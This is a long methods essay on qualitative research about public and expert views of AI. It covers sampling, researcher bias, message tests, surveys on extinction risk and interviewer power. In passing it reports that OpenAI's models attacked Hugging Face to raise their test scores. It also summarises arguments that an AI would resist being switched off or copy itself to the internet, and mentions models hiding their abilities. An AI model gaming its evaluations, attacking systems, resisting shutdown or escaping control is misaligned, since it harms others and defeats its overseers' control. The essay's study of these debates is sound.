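Few researchers justify their sample size. *What about N?* examined 220 published focus group studies and found that 183 gave no reason for the number of groups, while 28 cited saturation. It also reports the criticism that saturation is too vague to apply, because the usual definitions don't specify what counts as new or how many sessions without anything new are enough.

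Relying on published figures can make the reasoning circular. Frimpong and colleagues planned four groups because of Guest's percentages, then reported that they had reached saturation with four. They may be right, but they held no fifth group to test this, and attendance at their sessions ranged from two to six people. *Ten steps for specifying saturation in qualitative research* asks authors to define the group they want to describe, explain how they selected or excluded people and say what they did to reduce selection bias. Readers can then judge for whom the study reached saturation.

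*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes an alternative called information power. A study needs fewer participants if it has a narrow aim, a sample with closely relevant experience, an established theory and good conversations. By this standard, six engineers who have all dealt with the same AI failure may be enough to explain it, while thirty people who share only a nationality may be too few for a study of "attitudes to AI".

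### The chance of missing a view

Suppose that 10% of people would prefer software to a human boss, because they think their own boss treats them unfairly. If a team picks 32 people at random, the chance that none of them holds this view is 0.9 multiplied by itself 32 times:

0.9³² ≈ 0.034, or 3.4%.

Now suppose that people with this view are half as likely as others to join the study, perhaps because the invitation comes from that same boss. Their share of those who join falls from 10% to

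0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3%,

and the chance that all 32 places go to other people rises to

0.947³² ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The team would need about 63 participants to bring the risk back down to 3.4%. If recruitment excludes these people completely, for instance because they are agency workers without a company email address, adding participants will not reduce the risk.

The calculation assumes that each person joins independently of the others, but in snowballing, participants bring in others who think alike. Thirty-two people from three circles of friends hold a narrower range of views than 32 strangers, so the risk of missing a view is higher. The calculation also does not account for whether people who hold the view will voice it. If each of them has an even chance of keeping it to themselves, the risk that nobody in the biased sample mentions it rises to about 43%.

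### Experts who already share a concern

Selection matters just as much when the participants are experts, whether researchers interview them alone or in groups. For *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts interviewed researchers whom the organisers knew or had heard of at AI labs, safety organisations and universities. All of them were concerned about AI risk and spent at least part of their working time trying to reduce it. AI Impacts acknowledges that these people know the evidence well but also have an incentive to see it as stronger than it is, and it tells readers to treat the interviews as evidence for claims about AI risk, not as an unbiased review.

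Each interview dealt mainly with the evidence for existential risk that the researcher found most convincing. The collection can therefore provide strong versions of the arguments, which readers can check without knowing how many experts accept them. It can't show what proportion of AI researchers are concerned, or why a specialist who has studied the same evidence might remain unconvinced. Understanding those doubts would require asking unconvinced researchers for their best evidence too.

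If a researcher whose job is to reduce AI risk concedes that a well-known experiment proves little, that remark carries more weight than praise would, because it goes against the researcher's incentive. But the interviewees had some control over what became public, since AI Impacts was still waiting for permission to publish some of the summaries.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean looked for variety in opinion and background, seniority, and ease of access. All the interviewees accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could pose an existential risk. None came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a historically influential organisation in the field. McLean approached some of its staff, but none was available. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, and the project recorded hardly any reply,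 a gap McLean calls especially problematic.

Seven of the 17 interviewees broadly accepted the scenario in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly disagreed. McLean explains that the other eight may not have discussed it, since the interviews did not all cover the same topics. The number who accept the scenario could therefore be anywhere from seven to 15, or 41% to 88%. This range applies only to the sample, and the 17 may not resemble other AI safety experts.

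The interviews revealed more opposition to standard views than McLean had expected. A few clear dissenters are enough to show that such disagreement exists even among people who take existential risk seriously, but the interviews are poor evidence of how common it is. McLean deliberately sought a range of opinions, which probably gave dissenters a larger share of the sample than they have in the field. A large survey of AI researchers would be a better guide, although its results would also depend on who replies.

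### Searching for people whom research usually misses

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the social effects of data and AI, recruited participants in a more laborious way. In *Making good*, O'Keeffe (2025) describes a series of workshops with 47 people in Belfast, Southampton and the Brixton area of London about what "public good" means and how AI might serve it. The institute worked with six community researchers, two in each place, who were already active in local schools, churches or campaigns. They helped design the workshops, from the invitations to the catering.

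Each pair recruited differently. In Belfast, the researchers used the networks of Northern Ireland's voluntary sector. In Brixton, they approached people in cafés and libraries, and in Southampton they combined community events with social media. Applicants filled in an online form where they could say that they had experienced poverty or exclusion because of their citizenship status, that they were disabled, LGBTQIA+ or from a minoritised ethnic group, or that people in power did not listen to their community. The last description is broad enough for people from almost any background to choose.

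The team received 94 applications and chose 16 people in each place. About a third of the participants had experienced poverty and 26% had a disability. Some 19% had faced exclusion because of their citizenship status, including two people who could not work while waiting for a decision on their settlement applications. The team would have been unlikely to find many of these participants through a registry of research volunteers or a university mailing list.

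This took a lot of work. The whole team met for two hours a week over eight weeks, or 96 hours in total for the six community researchers alone, about as much time as Woudstra and colleagues spent on all their focus groups. The local teams held further meetings, and someone telephoned each selected participant for about ten minutes to explain the project and check that they understood what they were agreeing to. The institute also had to pay participants and provide venues and food.

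Local knowledge also created a conflict of interest. Institute staff had planned to choose the participants themselves, so that community researchers would not have to pick between people they knew. But they realised that the community researchers could better judge who would work well together and whether the research team would be safe. The two groups shared the decision in the end, which made better use of local knowledge but may have given the community researchers' acquaintances an advantage.

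The sample still had gaps. The team struggled to recruit men from lower socio-economic backgrounds, and most participants were between 25 and 54. The selectors first considered whether applicants could attend both in-person workshops and all three online sessions within about three weeks. That favours people without irregular shifts or heavy caring duties, although some participants did have caring responsibilities.

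Recruiting through voluntary networks may also have influenced the findings. Many participants worked in charities, volunteered or campaigned, and O'Keeffe writes that they all had helping others in common. They wanted AI to benefit everyone and protect the most vulnerable. Other people in the same cities may well share these views, but participants recruited through charities are likely to express them either way.

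The project also did not specifically look for people with poor digital skills. They could take part, but they had to apply through an online form and attend the sessions about AI over Zoom. The survey in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), from the same wider research programme, oversampled people with low digital skills, people on lower incomes and people of Black or Asian ethnicity, meaning that it recruited more of them than their share of the population would require. Researchers can later weight survey answers so that each group counts in proportion to its real size. They cannot correct a focus group in this way, because they cannot add to a transcript what an absent person would have said or how the others would have replied.

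## How do the researchers' own views shape the findings?

Participants respond to questions and material that the researchers chose. Suppose a hospital commissions a study of why nurses resist software that drafts patients' notes, which presupposes that they do. The team opens its topic guide with "What worries you about the software?" and shows the group a news story about a wrong dose in a drafted note. When one nurse complains about errors, the moderator nods and asks for another example. When a second nurse says that the software gets her home on time, the moderator thanks her and moves on. The transcript has three pages on errors and one line on getting home. The analyst divides the complaints among four codes, gives the other remark one, and quotes the angriest nurse in the summary.

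Researcher bias entered this study at every stage and is easiest to correct in the last ones, where another analyst can recode the transcript or choose different quotations. But nobody can recover what the second nurse would have said if the moderator had asked her for an example too. Demand cues cause the same problem, because they change the answers. A participant who guesses what the researcher hopes to hear may say it out of politeness or contradict it out of irritation.

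### A participant who suspected a right answer

For *Mental health professionals' experiences of working with parents with psychosis*, Radley, Barlow and Johns (2021) held three focus groups with 19 nurses, social workers and other staff of an English health service trust. They wanted to know what patients with psychosis need as parents and what stops staff from helping their families. Radley moderated the groups, and in one of them a participant implied several times that Radley was looking for a particular answer.

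The researchers don't say which answer the participant had in mind, but a participant could reasonably have guessed that they wanted to hear support for working with whole families. After the first group, the researchers became interested in how important staff thought it was to recognise that a patient is also a parent, and Radley raised the subject in the other two groups. The article also cites a British policy, Think Family, under which services should identify patients' children and put families in touch with other agencies. It ends by calling for training that would help staff work with whole families.

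Moderators often ask about a subject that came up in an earlier group, which can produce better answers. But if the subject then comes up in every later group, its recurrence is no longer independent evidence that it matters to participants.

If Radley did give participants a cue, some still disagreed with it. They said that they treated someone as a patient first and a parent second, often because they lacked the time or training to do more. If the team did favour working with whole families, these remarks are especially credible. Remarks that agreed with the team are harder to judge, because Radley transcribed and coded the recordings before discussing the themes with her colleagues. The person who may have given the cue was therefore also the first to interpret the answers.

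### Who wrote the message, and what changed

Radley would presumably have preferred to give no cue at all, but in a message test the researchers try to persuade participants on purpose. Engagious, the firm that ran the AI dial tests in July and August 2026, offers to "test, refine, and validate" a client's message, and its *We solve messaging challenges* describes the aim as developing winning messages. The firm is open about this in its summary of the AI tests, writing of the first round that "we argued that respondents should be worried".

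The firm began with the hypothesis that a persuasive script should start with problems that already bother people, use the credibility this earns to raise concern about catastrophic risks, and then make the case for regulation. The version Engagious recommends starts with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It continues with the Hugging Face incident and future catastrophes, and closes with six policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

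The Hugging Face story was only one of several differences between the two rounds.

| | First round, 28 and 29 July | Second round, 13 and 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear a catastrophe | Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Effect of AI on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanising |
| Science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | The script admits that the risk sounds like Hollywood |
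| News of the incident | OpenAI had disclosed its role a week earlier | More details had come out on 6 August |

Some of the gain among conservatives may have come from dropping the AI executives, whom they may have distrusted, rather than from adding the story. The argument that AI is dehumanising also scored much better than the one it replaced, and listeners who have just agreed with one claim may be more willing to accept the next, whatever it is. Admitting that the risk sounds like a film could have helped too, because it answers an objection before anyone raises it.

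News coverage is a weaker but possible explanation for participants' reactions. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). So the incident was public before the first round, although the script did not use it. SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026) appeared a week before the second round. Engagious reports that most participants had not heard of the incident when they arrived, so coverage of it cannot easily explain their reactions. They may still have come across other alarming reports about AI that summer.

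Engagious writes that the full extent of the incident became known between the rounds. But OpenAI, the company at the centre of the incident, published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, six days after the last session. Participants therefore reacted to a version of the story written before OpenAI's account was available.

To isolate the story's effect, the firm would have to assign people at random to two scripts that differed only in whether they included it. It would also need enough people. Engagious does not say how many took part in the AI tests. For scale, Lopez (2026), in *Even as anxieties grow under Trump, these swing voters aren't ready*, describes two online focus groups that Engagious helped to run for another project, with 12 voters in all. If the AI tests had one group of six for each combination of sex and ideology, each round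 included 12 conservatives. Suppose that people rate a message from 0 to 100 and that their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the averages of two separate sets of 12 people then has a standard error of

20 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 8 points.

A rise from 45 to 60 would look large, but it is less than two standard errors, so chance alone could plausibly produce it. The comparisons between men and women would be even less reliable. For example, some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, but on these assumptions the group had only six men in each round.

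Engagious also does not say whether the second round used new people. If the same people came back, they would have had two weeks to think about the first script, though chance differences between samples would matter less. New participants would have heard the argument for the first time, but they might have been easier to persuade from the start.

Participants also heard a "techno-optimistic" script that argued against safety rules. They did not believe its promises about health, food production and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious calls many of the script's arguments weak but does not say who wrote it. If the people who wrote the safety script also wrote this one, participants may have rejected a version that few real opponents would defend. An opponent might have left out these promises and argued that the rules would protect large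 companies from smaller competitors. Engagious does not name a client either, so readers cannot tell who paid for the research or what result they hoped for.

Some findings are useful despite these gaps. First-round participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This counts against the firm's hypothesis, since it suggests that a campaign for those policies may not need to frighten people first. The argument that AI makes people dumber failed, which is also informative. Participants who used AI did not think it was making them dumber, though they worried about its effect on children.

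### Persuading people and learning what they think

A message that persuades a focus group may still fail in a campaign. In Cross Tabs' *Say What You're For, with Anat Shenker-Osorio* (2025), Shenker-Osorio, a strategist, argues that most political message testing does not reflect how people encounter campaigns. Dial-test participants have agreed to listen to a full script, but outside the session they might see ten seconds of it on a phone, followed by an opponent's reply.

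Research by a group called Seismic seems to conflict with the Engagious result. According to a contributor to the discussion of *Messages frames and messengers*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, Seismic found that messages about existential risk did worst in almost every demographic. Both findings could be right. The Engagious script covered familiar problems and a real incident before it reached existential risk, and a message that starts with human extinction may be received differently.

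A researcher who wants to know what people already think should prompt them as little as possible. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults open questions about AI in March and April 2026 and recorded their spoken answers. The firm promotes this as a way to hear what people raise "without being led". The questions still told everyone that the subject was AI, and the firm then had to sort the answers into categories. But people who mentioned electricity bills had thought of them without a script, whereas the script for the Engagious sessions brought up data centres.

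Surveying the same people before and after they hear a message measures persuasion more directly. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares did this at Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026 and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

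Soares gave the talk, Kestin led the conversation that followed, and they wrote the study together. Kestin raised counterarguments with Soares, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. They acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates, although the poll was anonymous. The average estimate rose by about six points, and politeness alone could explain a change of that size.

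However, if all participants were equally polite, politeness would not explain who changed their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This pattern is consistent with the arguments being new to some listeners and familiar to others, but newcomers may also be more eager to please a speaker who knows more than they do. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people surprised by the talk might have underestimated how much they knew before.

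### When participants argue back

A message can also make participants resist. In *Are we saying every time you drink, you'll get cancer?*, Ma and colleagues (2024) describe focus groups in which 30 moderate and heavy drinkers looked at proposed warning labels about alcohol and cancer. The researchers had not told them that the sessions would deal with cancer, and many did not know that alcohol increases the risk. Some disputed the message, and others changed it, for instance by saying the man in a picture was ill because he drank excessively. When some members of a group reacted this way, the others became more likely to do so.

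Ma and colleagues call these reactions defensive, meaning that people were protecting their self-image from a threat. That may be right for a heavy drinker who insists that only other people drink heavily. It is less convincing for the participant who asked how much drinking causes the problem, because the risk does depend on the amount. Researchers who are sure a message is true can easily mistake a reasonable question for resistance.

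It is especially easy for analysts to let their own views shape their coding when the topic is AI risk, because experts disagree about the size of the danger. Suppose a participant says that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products seem powerful. An analyst who shares the executives' fears might code this as "denial", and one who doesn't might code it as "distrust of industry". The second code is closer to what the participant said, and it leaves open whether the participant is right.

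The article proposes four ways for a moderator to reduce defensiveness: showing empathy, telling a personal story, warning participants that the subject may be uncomfortable, or letting them reflect on their values and strengths before they see the message. A neutral warning seems harmless and gives people a chance to prepare, but some of the other suggestions could become demand cues. Ma, who led the study, suggests that describing the shock of first learning about alcohol and cancer might have helped, but this would also have shown participants how to react. One suggested question, about why it is important for researchers to inform consumers about health risks, assumes that it is important. Researchers who want to know whether people accept a warning should avoid these techniques, though they may suit a campaign meant to persuade.

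### Asking AI researchers about extinction

Researchers who survey experts face the same choice between raising a risk and waiting to see whether anyone mentions it. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%.

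In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to this approach. They point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. They argue that the question treats AI researchers as people who can foresee the future, reveals little about how varied and uncertain their views are, and does not let them describe risk in another way.

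The UCL team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered this question. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk, a result the team calls a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

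In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, someone had to decide which answers counted as existential risk. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 codes, and the team then agreed on a final list of 51. The main coder acknowledges that subjective judgement influenced the categories. Several codes on the full list overlap with the 2023 question or come close to it.

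| Code | Share of answers | What one respondent wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI and human extinction |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | High-stakes decisions by AI that may not share human interests |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Artificial general intelligence |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans losing power as AI systems become more capable |

Together these codes account for at most 10.4% of answers, since one answer could have up to three codes. That is almost as much as malicious use, the largest single code. Not everyone counted in the table feared a catastrophe. A worry about alignment, for example, might concern a system that handles loan applications. But the 2023 question included disempowerment, so the 3% leaves out some people whose worry that question would have covered. Karanam also says the figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about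 controlling advanced AI.

Combining codes strengthens another of the UCL team's conclusions. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. More of these researchers named what people do with AI than what AI might do by itself, however the answers are sorted.

The choice of quotations also affects how readers understand the findings. To illustrate the code for malicious use, the team quotes someone who says they are not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue. About 394 answers had this code, and readers cannot tell how many of the others dismissed that danger. The quotation makes the category look more like a rejection of existential risk than the code requires.

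Even within the UCL survey, the form of the question changed which risks stood out. When offered a list of possible harms, researchers most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime, but only 4% brought up privacy when asked for their biggest worry. A list reminds people of problems they consider real but would not have mentioned first.

The best argument for asking about probabilities is that an unlikely event can still deserve attention. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI will almost certainly spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. If they all worry most about misinformation, their answers to the UCL question will show no concern about extinction, while their answers to the 2023 question will have a median of 5%. Both results would be accurate, but a government that saw only the first might conclude that the experts considered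 extinction impossible.

Probabilities also reveal some disagreements. In the 2023 survey, the average was 16.2% and the median was 5%, so a minority gave much higher estimates than most. The figures don't show why, and someone who had never considered the question might have chosen 5% because it sounds small but not dismissive. Researchers can also compare groups or years by repeating the same wording, but even small changes spoil the comparison. Kestin and Soares borrowed the question but told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which could have raised the estimates.

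Other surveys cover only a limited period. MIT Sloan's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* reports the Delphi panel's view of the next five years and lists competitive pressure and dangerous AI capabilities among the main threats. An expert who expects a catastrophe in 2040 might agree with that ranking and still consider the catastrophe more important than anything on it.

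People chose whether to reply to the 2023 survey and the UCL survey, so neither has a random sample of AI researchers. The UCL team gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of those invited.

### Arguing with the people in the study

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, combined open questions with deliberate persuasion. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 86 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Gates left risks from advanced AI out of the invitation to avoid biasing the sample. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with what the researcher found most exciting and most worrying about AI. The answers ranged from unfair algorithms to another "AI winter", a long period with little progress.

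Gates then presented two arguments for existential risk. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems would have a reason to stop people from switching them off, because they cannot achieve their goals once switched off. Many interviewees accepted the first argument, partly because they had seen similar problems in existing systems. They were more sceptical of the second.

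When interviewees raised objections, Gates often argued back. Some said people could physically stop a dangerous AI, and Gates replied that an intelligent system might expect this and copy itself to the internet first. Such exchanges can show whether an objection is a passing thought or one the person can defend. Only about 39% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, so many were probably forming an opinion as they spoke.

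Gates describes challenging people who doubted the arguments, but not those who agreed. Someone who said "that sounds right" could move on, while a sceptic had to keep defending their position. The interviews therefore tested the objections more thoroughly than the agreement. Some people considered consciousness essential to the subject, but Gates tried to steer people away from it because an AI system could be dangerous without being conscious.

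At the end, some interviewees said they would work on long-term safety now that they had heard about the problem, but most were not very interested in changing fields. Gates reported these answers in a talk a few months later, when few of the interviewees would have had time to start a new research project. A promise made to someone who has just spent an hour arguing for the cause is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind. The evidence would be stronger if another researcher had asked the interviewees a year later what they were working on, without mentioning the conversation.

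Other interviewees said they would first need to see examples in current systems. In 2022, Gates agreed that no existing AI behaved as the second argument predicted. Four years later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to improve their test scores. Some of the 86 may have changed their minds, but an interviewer who asked them today could not easily separate the effect of Gates's arguments from the effect of what they have since seen AI do.

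## How does power between interviewer and participant affect the answers?

Gates controlled the arguments in the interviews with machine learning researchers, but the researchers decided how much to say, and any of them could have ended the conversation. The balance of power would have been different if Gates had been their employer, or if they had known nothing about AI. To judge which answers to doubt, readers need to know who could steer a conversation and who had something to lose from it.

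### Is an interview a dialogue?

*Dominance Through Interviews and Dialogues* (Kvale, 2006) questions how qualitative researchers often describe the interview, as a warm, caring dialogue that empowers the participant. The interviewer chooses the topic, asks the questions and pursues a purpose that the participant may not fully know. *The Influence of Power Shifts in Data Collection and Analysis Stages* (Anyan, 2013) summarises Kvale's argument that the interviewer also has a monopoly of interpretation afterwards. Participants seldom see the analysis before publication, so they have less chance to correct a misunderstanding than they would in a conversation with a friend.

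A friendly manner can make this power harder to notice. Berner-Rodoreda, Bärnighausen and colleagues recount in *From Doxastic to Epistemic* (2018) that from around the 1980s critics accused interviewers of faking friendship to get people's stories. An office worker might, for example, tell a sympathetic interviewer that she pastes clients' details into a chatbot her employer has banned. She may be speaking as she would to a friend, but the remark will go into a report that her employer can read. Kvale concluded that researchers must recognise such power for their work to be both objective and ethical.

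The main reply, which Kvale accepted, is that participants have power too. They can answer a different question from the one the interviewer asked, keep things to themselves or say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. They can also question the interviewer or leave. Anyan gives an example from his interviews with six people who had high blood pressure. One patient told him that the recording was "too much", and her face and voice suggested that she did not want to go on. She agreed to continue after Anyan explained that he needed the recording only to make a transcript and promised to delete it later.

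Anyan sees this as power moving back and forth, because the patient could have stopped the interview and he had to persuade her to stay. But she had objected to the recorder, and he could have offered to switch it off and take notes. Readers have only his account of the exchange, so they can't tell whether the explanation reassured her or she gave in. The example therefore supports Kvale's argument at least as much as it counts against it.

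Kosunen and Kauko (2016), in *Valtasuhteet tutkimushaastattelussa* ("Power relations in the research interview"), drew on 38 interviews with policymakers and 97 with parents. They found that the relationship changes before, during and after the conversation. For instance, a minister can refuse to meet a researcher but has much less control over how the researcher later interprets the transcript. Almlund, in *The unequal power relation in the final interpretation*, objects that the methods literature tells researchers to be aware of inequality in the interview but neglects how to deal with it in the final interpretation. Participants' power to withhold information does not solve that problem, since it only limits the material the analyst can interpret.

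### When a specialist questions laypeople

If an AI safety researcher asks a group of parents whether they worry about "misaligned" systems, a father who does not know the word may nod and say it sounds worrying rather than admit this to someone who clearly does. The transcript would then overstate how much he understands and how far he agrees with the researcher. Some people are irritated by expertise and dismiss the risk instead, but in a polite, paid session, too much agreement is the more likely error.

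Anyan tried to reduce such deference by telling patients about his academic background before each interview and stressing that he was a student, not a medical officer. This gave them less reason to fear that a wrong answer would affect their treatment. However, he warns that participants may still see an interviewer as powerful even after the interviewer has tried to give up that power. For example, participants may still defer to an AI researcher who says "there are no right answers", because the researcher knows how the systems work.

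Common interviewing advice can make confusion harder to detect. In many of the styles that Berner-Rodoreda and colleagues review, the interviewer listens and probes but does not share knowledge or challenge the participant, for fear of influencing the answers. Ann Oakley, a sociologist who interviewed women in London before and after they gave birth, came to reject this rule after answering hundreds of their questions. Answering a participant's question about AI may change what they say next, but the question is useful evidence of how they picture the system, for example when they ask whether a chatbot knows when it is lying.

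A moderator can check for confusion by asking participants to describe the danger in their own words. If the father says that a misaligned system is one that criminals have hacked, he was agreeing with a different claim earlier. Deference is harder to see in a single transcript. To measure it, the team could randomly assign some groups to a moderator who uses the same topic guide but isn't introduced as an expert. If participants agree with the safety researcher much more often than with the other moderator, some of that agreement is probably deference.

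### When the researcher has a stake in the programme

Staff who criticise a programme to the person who runs it may damage a working relationship, or their prospects if the remark reaches a manager. This risk was unusually clear in the study reported in *It Doesn’t Look Like Work, but it Works* (Poulsen, Hybholt and colleagues, 2026). Mental health services in the Danish region of Zealand had told psychiatric staff to stop using force to prevent patients from harming themselves, and to talk with them instead, unless a patient's life was in immediate danger. A psychologist designed the training for this new strategy, taught it to 188 staff on five wards in 2023 and supervised them afterwards. A year later, the same psychologist invited staff to focus groups about the strategy and the training, moderated all four groups and coded the transcripts.

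She told the 25 participants that their answers were confidential and unrelated to any evaluation of their work, and she encouraged criticism. She also said she had helped to deliver parts of the training, which understated her role, although people who had sat in her classes would have known she did more.

Participants did criticise the strategy. One said that it felt strange to let a patient go on harming herself, as if the staff didn't care. Another questioned whether a nurse should have to judge when someone had cut too deep. These remarks are credible because they went against what the moderator had taught. But the published criticisms are about the strategy, the staffing and unhelpful colleagues, and none is about the training itself. One participant praised the trainer, who was leading the discussion, saying that after seeing how much the use of coercion had fallen, "it clicked for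 me that she [the trainer] was right".

The participant may well have meant it, since a large fall in coercion would be a good reason to change one's mind. Ward records could confirm such a fall, but the article gives no figures. The analysis also used a model of organisational change in which people abandon old habits, try new ones and then settle into them. That model makes it easy to treat doubts as a stage on the way to acceptance, even when some staff still have them.

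In their passage on reflexivity, Poulsen and colleagues acknowledge the double role and the risk that participants gave socially desirable answers. Their list of limitations omits the double role and mentions only the researcher's background in psychiatry. They also report that no invited staff declined to take part, but later contradict this by warning that participants may have been more engaged with the strategy than those who declined. Whether anyone declined matters because the strategy's firmest opponents had the most reason to avoid spending two and a half hours with its trainer.

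Her familiarity with the wards probably helped too. One participant admitted to being perhaps the quickest to run from patients who harmed themselves, which they might not have told a stranger. Because the trainer was present, readers have more reason to doubt praise for her programme than to doubt admissions that made the speaker look bad.

An AI company would create a similar conflict if it had its safety team interview engineers about the team's own reviews. The engineers would probably hold back criticism of the reviews and complain about less sensitive matters, such as deadlines. Some might exaggerate a staff shortage if they thought the interviewer could persuade management to hire more people. The company could have an outsider lead a randomly chosen half of the sessions and compare both sets of transcripts with its records. If engineers tell the outsider that colleagues skip reviews,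 but tell the safety team only that reviews take too long, the safety team's transcripts are misleading.

### When the participant is powerful

A doctoral student who wants to interview the head of an AI company has far less control over the interview. The executive decides whether it takes place, how long it lasts and, often, which remarks the student may quote.

*The Hustle* (2023), by a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, draws on a study of people who design AI recruitment tools. The "hustle" is the pushing and jostling a researcher must do to get access when these people resist. It forces the researcher to network, affects how much data they can collect, determines the study's design and changes the interviews. For example, a researcher who hoped to compare ten companies might end up with the four that replied. If the head of one of them has promised to introduce the researcher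 to two colleagues, the researcher also has a reason not to press too hard on why the company's tool rejects more women than men.

Readers often can't tell how much of this happened. The political scientist Ozlem Tuncel found that many articles based on interviews with elites omit essential information about who the participants were and how the researchers recruited them. Reporting was much better in articles with appendices. A list of who declined to take part would be especially useful in research on AI companies, because the companies that decline may have the most to hide.

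In *Elite interviewing in professional organizations*, Empson (2017) asked the heads of law, accounting and consulting firms how they saw requests for research interviews. One senior partner said very junior researchers were more likely to be refused because their interviews were "often a waste of time". Those who accept may be curious or want time to reflect, but some hope to learn what their competitors think. An AI executive could likewise ask whether other companies had given the same answer about safety testing, and a student interviewer eager to please might reveal too much.

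Timing can matter as much as persistence. The chairman of a large accounting firm turned Empson down at a politically difficult moment for the firm. She spent two years building a relationship with him, and when he retired he recommended her to his successor, who was curious about the firm and had no record of his own to defend. Researchers studying decisions at an AI company might get franker answers from the people who made them once those people have left, though by then they may remember less or hold grudges.

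Powerful participants can also use the interview to promote their own version of events. Menzies (2025), in *Elite Interviewing as an In-Betweener*, reflects on 22 interviews with people who had shaped education policy in England. Some seemed stuck in "broadcast" mode, and one brought notes on what he wanted to say about good policy making. At an AI company, how participants slant their answers depends on the company's interests. Staff at a firm that sells software to hospitals may play down errors, while staff at a firm that wants strict rules for its rivals may dwell on catastrophic risks. Answers are likely to lean towards what the organisation says in public, so an alarming answer isn't necessarily candid.

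Menzies, a former think-tank leader, knew enough to challenge some of these accounts. One participant blamed two people for a policy blunder and avoided a question about why the government had not acted differently. When Menzies described what he remembered of the period, the participant began a sentence with "the way we", switched to naming a minister, and conceded that the announcement had gone badly wrong. He then blamed the prime minister's office and, later, an opposition politician. The exchange showed how this participant distributed the blame, though it didn't establish who was responsible. A student without inside knowledge could try the same thing with a dated document or a former employee's account.

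Seniority alone does not predict how an interview will go. *Positionality, Power, and Positions of Power* (Glas, 2021) draws on more than 100 interviews to argue that "elite" is neither a uniform nor a fixed category. Menzies's experience supports this. Two participants lectured him, but a former colleague of theirs with similar status was humble and open about mistakes. The participant he knew best was unusually reticent and later explained that the civil service code had restricted him. Another person under the same code, whom Menzies knew less well, had felt free to talk. Similarly, a confidentiality agreement could lead some AI engineers to avoid a whole subject and others to leave out only a few details.

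Power can also shift with the subject. An AI company's chief executive may be comfortable discussing strategy but unsure of the answer when a doctoral student asks how the company would detect a model that hides its abilities. Menzies calls himself an "in-betweener" because he was close to some policymakers and an outsider to others. Being close to them made access easier, but it also tempted him to appear to be on their side. An interviewer who hopes to work at an AI company has a similar reason to be gentle with its executives.

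Even after the interview, participants may influence what readers see. Menzies often showed people their quotations before using them, even when he had promised anonymity. This protects participants who trusted the interviewer, but it also lets them soften an embarrassing remark. Researchers can keep their promises and still report how many quotations participants withdrew or changed.

### When both are experts

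Interviews between people of similar standing have received less attention. Most of the literature on power in interviews is about disadvantaged people or influential elites, according to *Interviewing respondents with a similar social status* (2025). In *Studying Sideways*, Plesner (2011) analysed interviews with sociologists and journalists who shared some of the researcher's professional background. The participants negotiated the conversation with the interviewer, and both sides used many of the same concepts. Plesner argues that interviewers in this position should sometimes provoke confrontation and disagreement to improve the research, rather than to draw attention to inequality.

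An interviewer and participant who are peers can agree too easily. Two AI safety researchers might both call a model "deceptive", the participant because it tells users what they want to hear and the interviewer because it seems to be hiding a plan. If the interviewer just nods, the transcript will show an agreement that doesn't exist. Saying "surely flattery isn't deception" would make the participant explain the term. The interviewer should challenge even familiar views this way, because peers are least likely to question assumptions they share.

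Berner-Rodoreda and colleagues suggest that academics and specialists are less likely than other people to take offence at a challenge, since they face questions all the time. They propose a "deliberative interview", in which the participant receives a thorough briefing and then debates the subject with the interviewer as a near equal. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether this produces new knowledge. A layperson interviewed this way might abandon a sound objection because a specialist interviewer argues better. In a transcript, someone who changes their mind and explains why has probably responded to the argument, but a reply such as "I suppose you'd know" suggests deference.

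### Does a group weaken the moderator's power?

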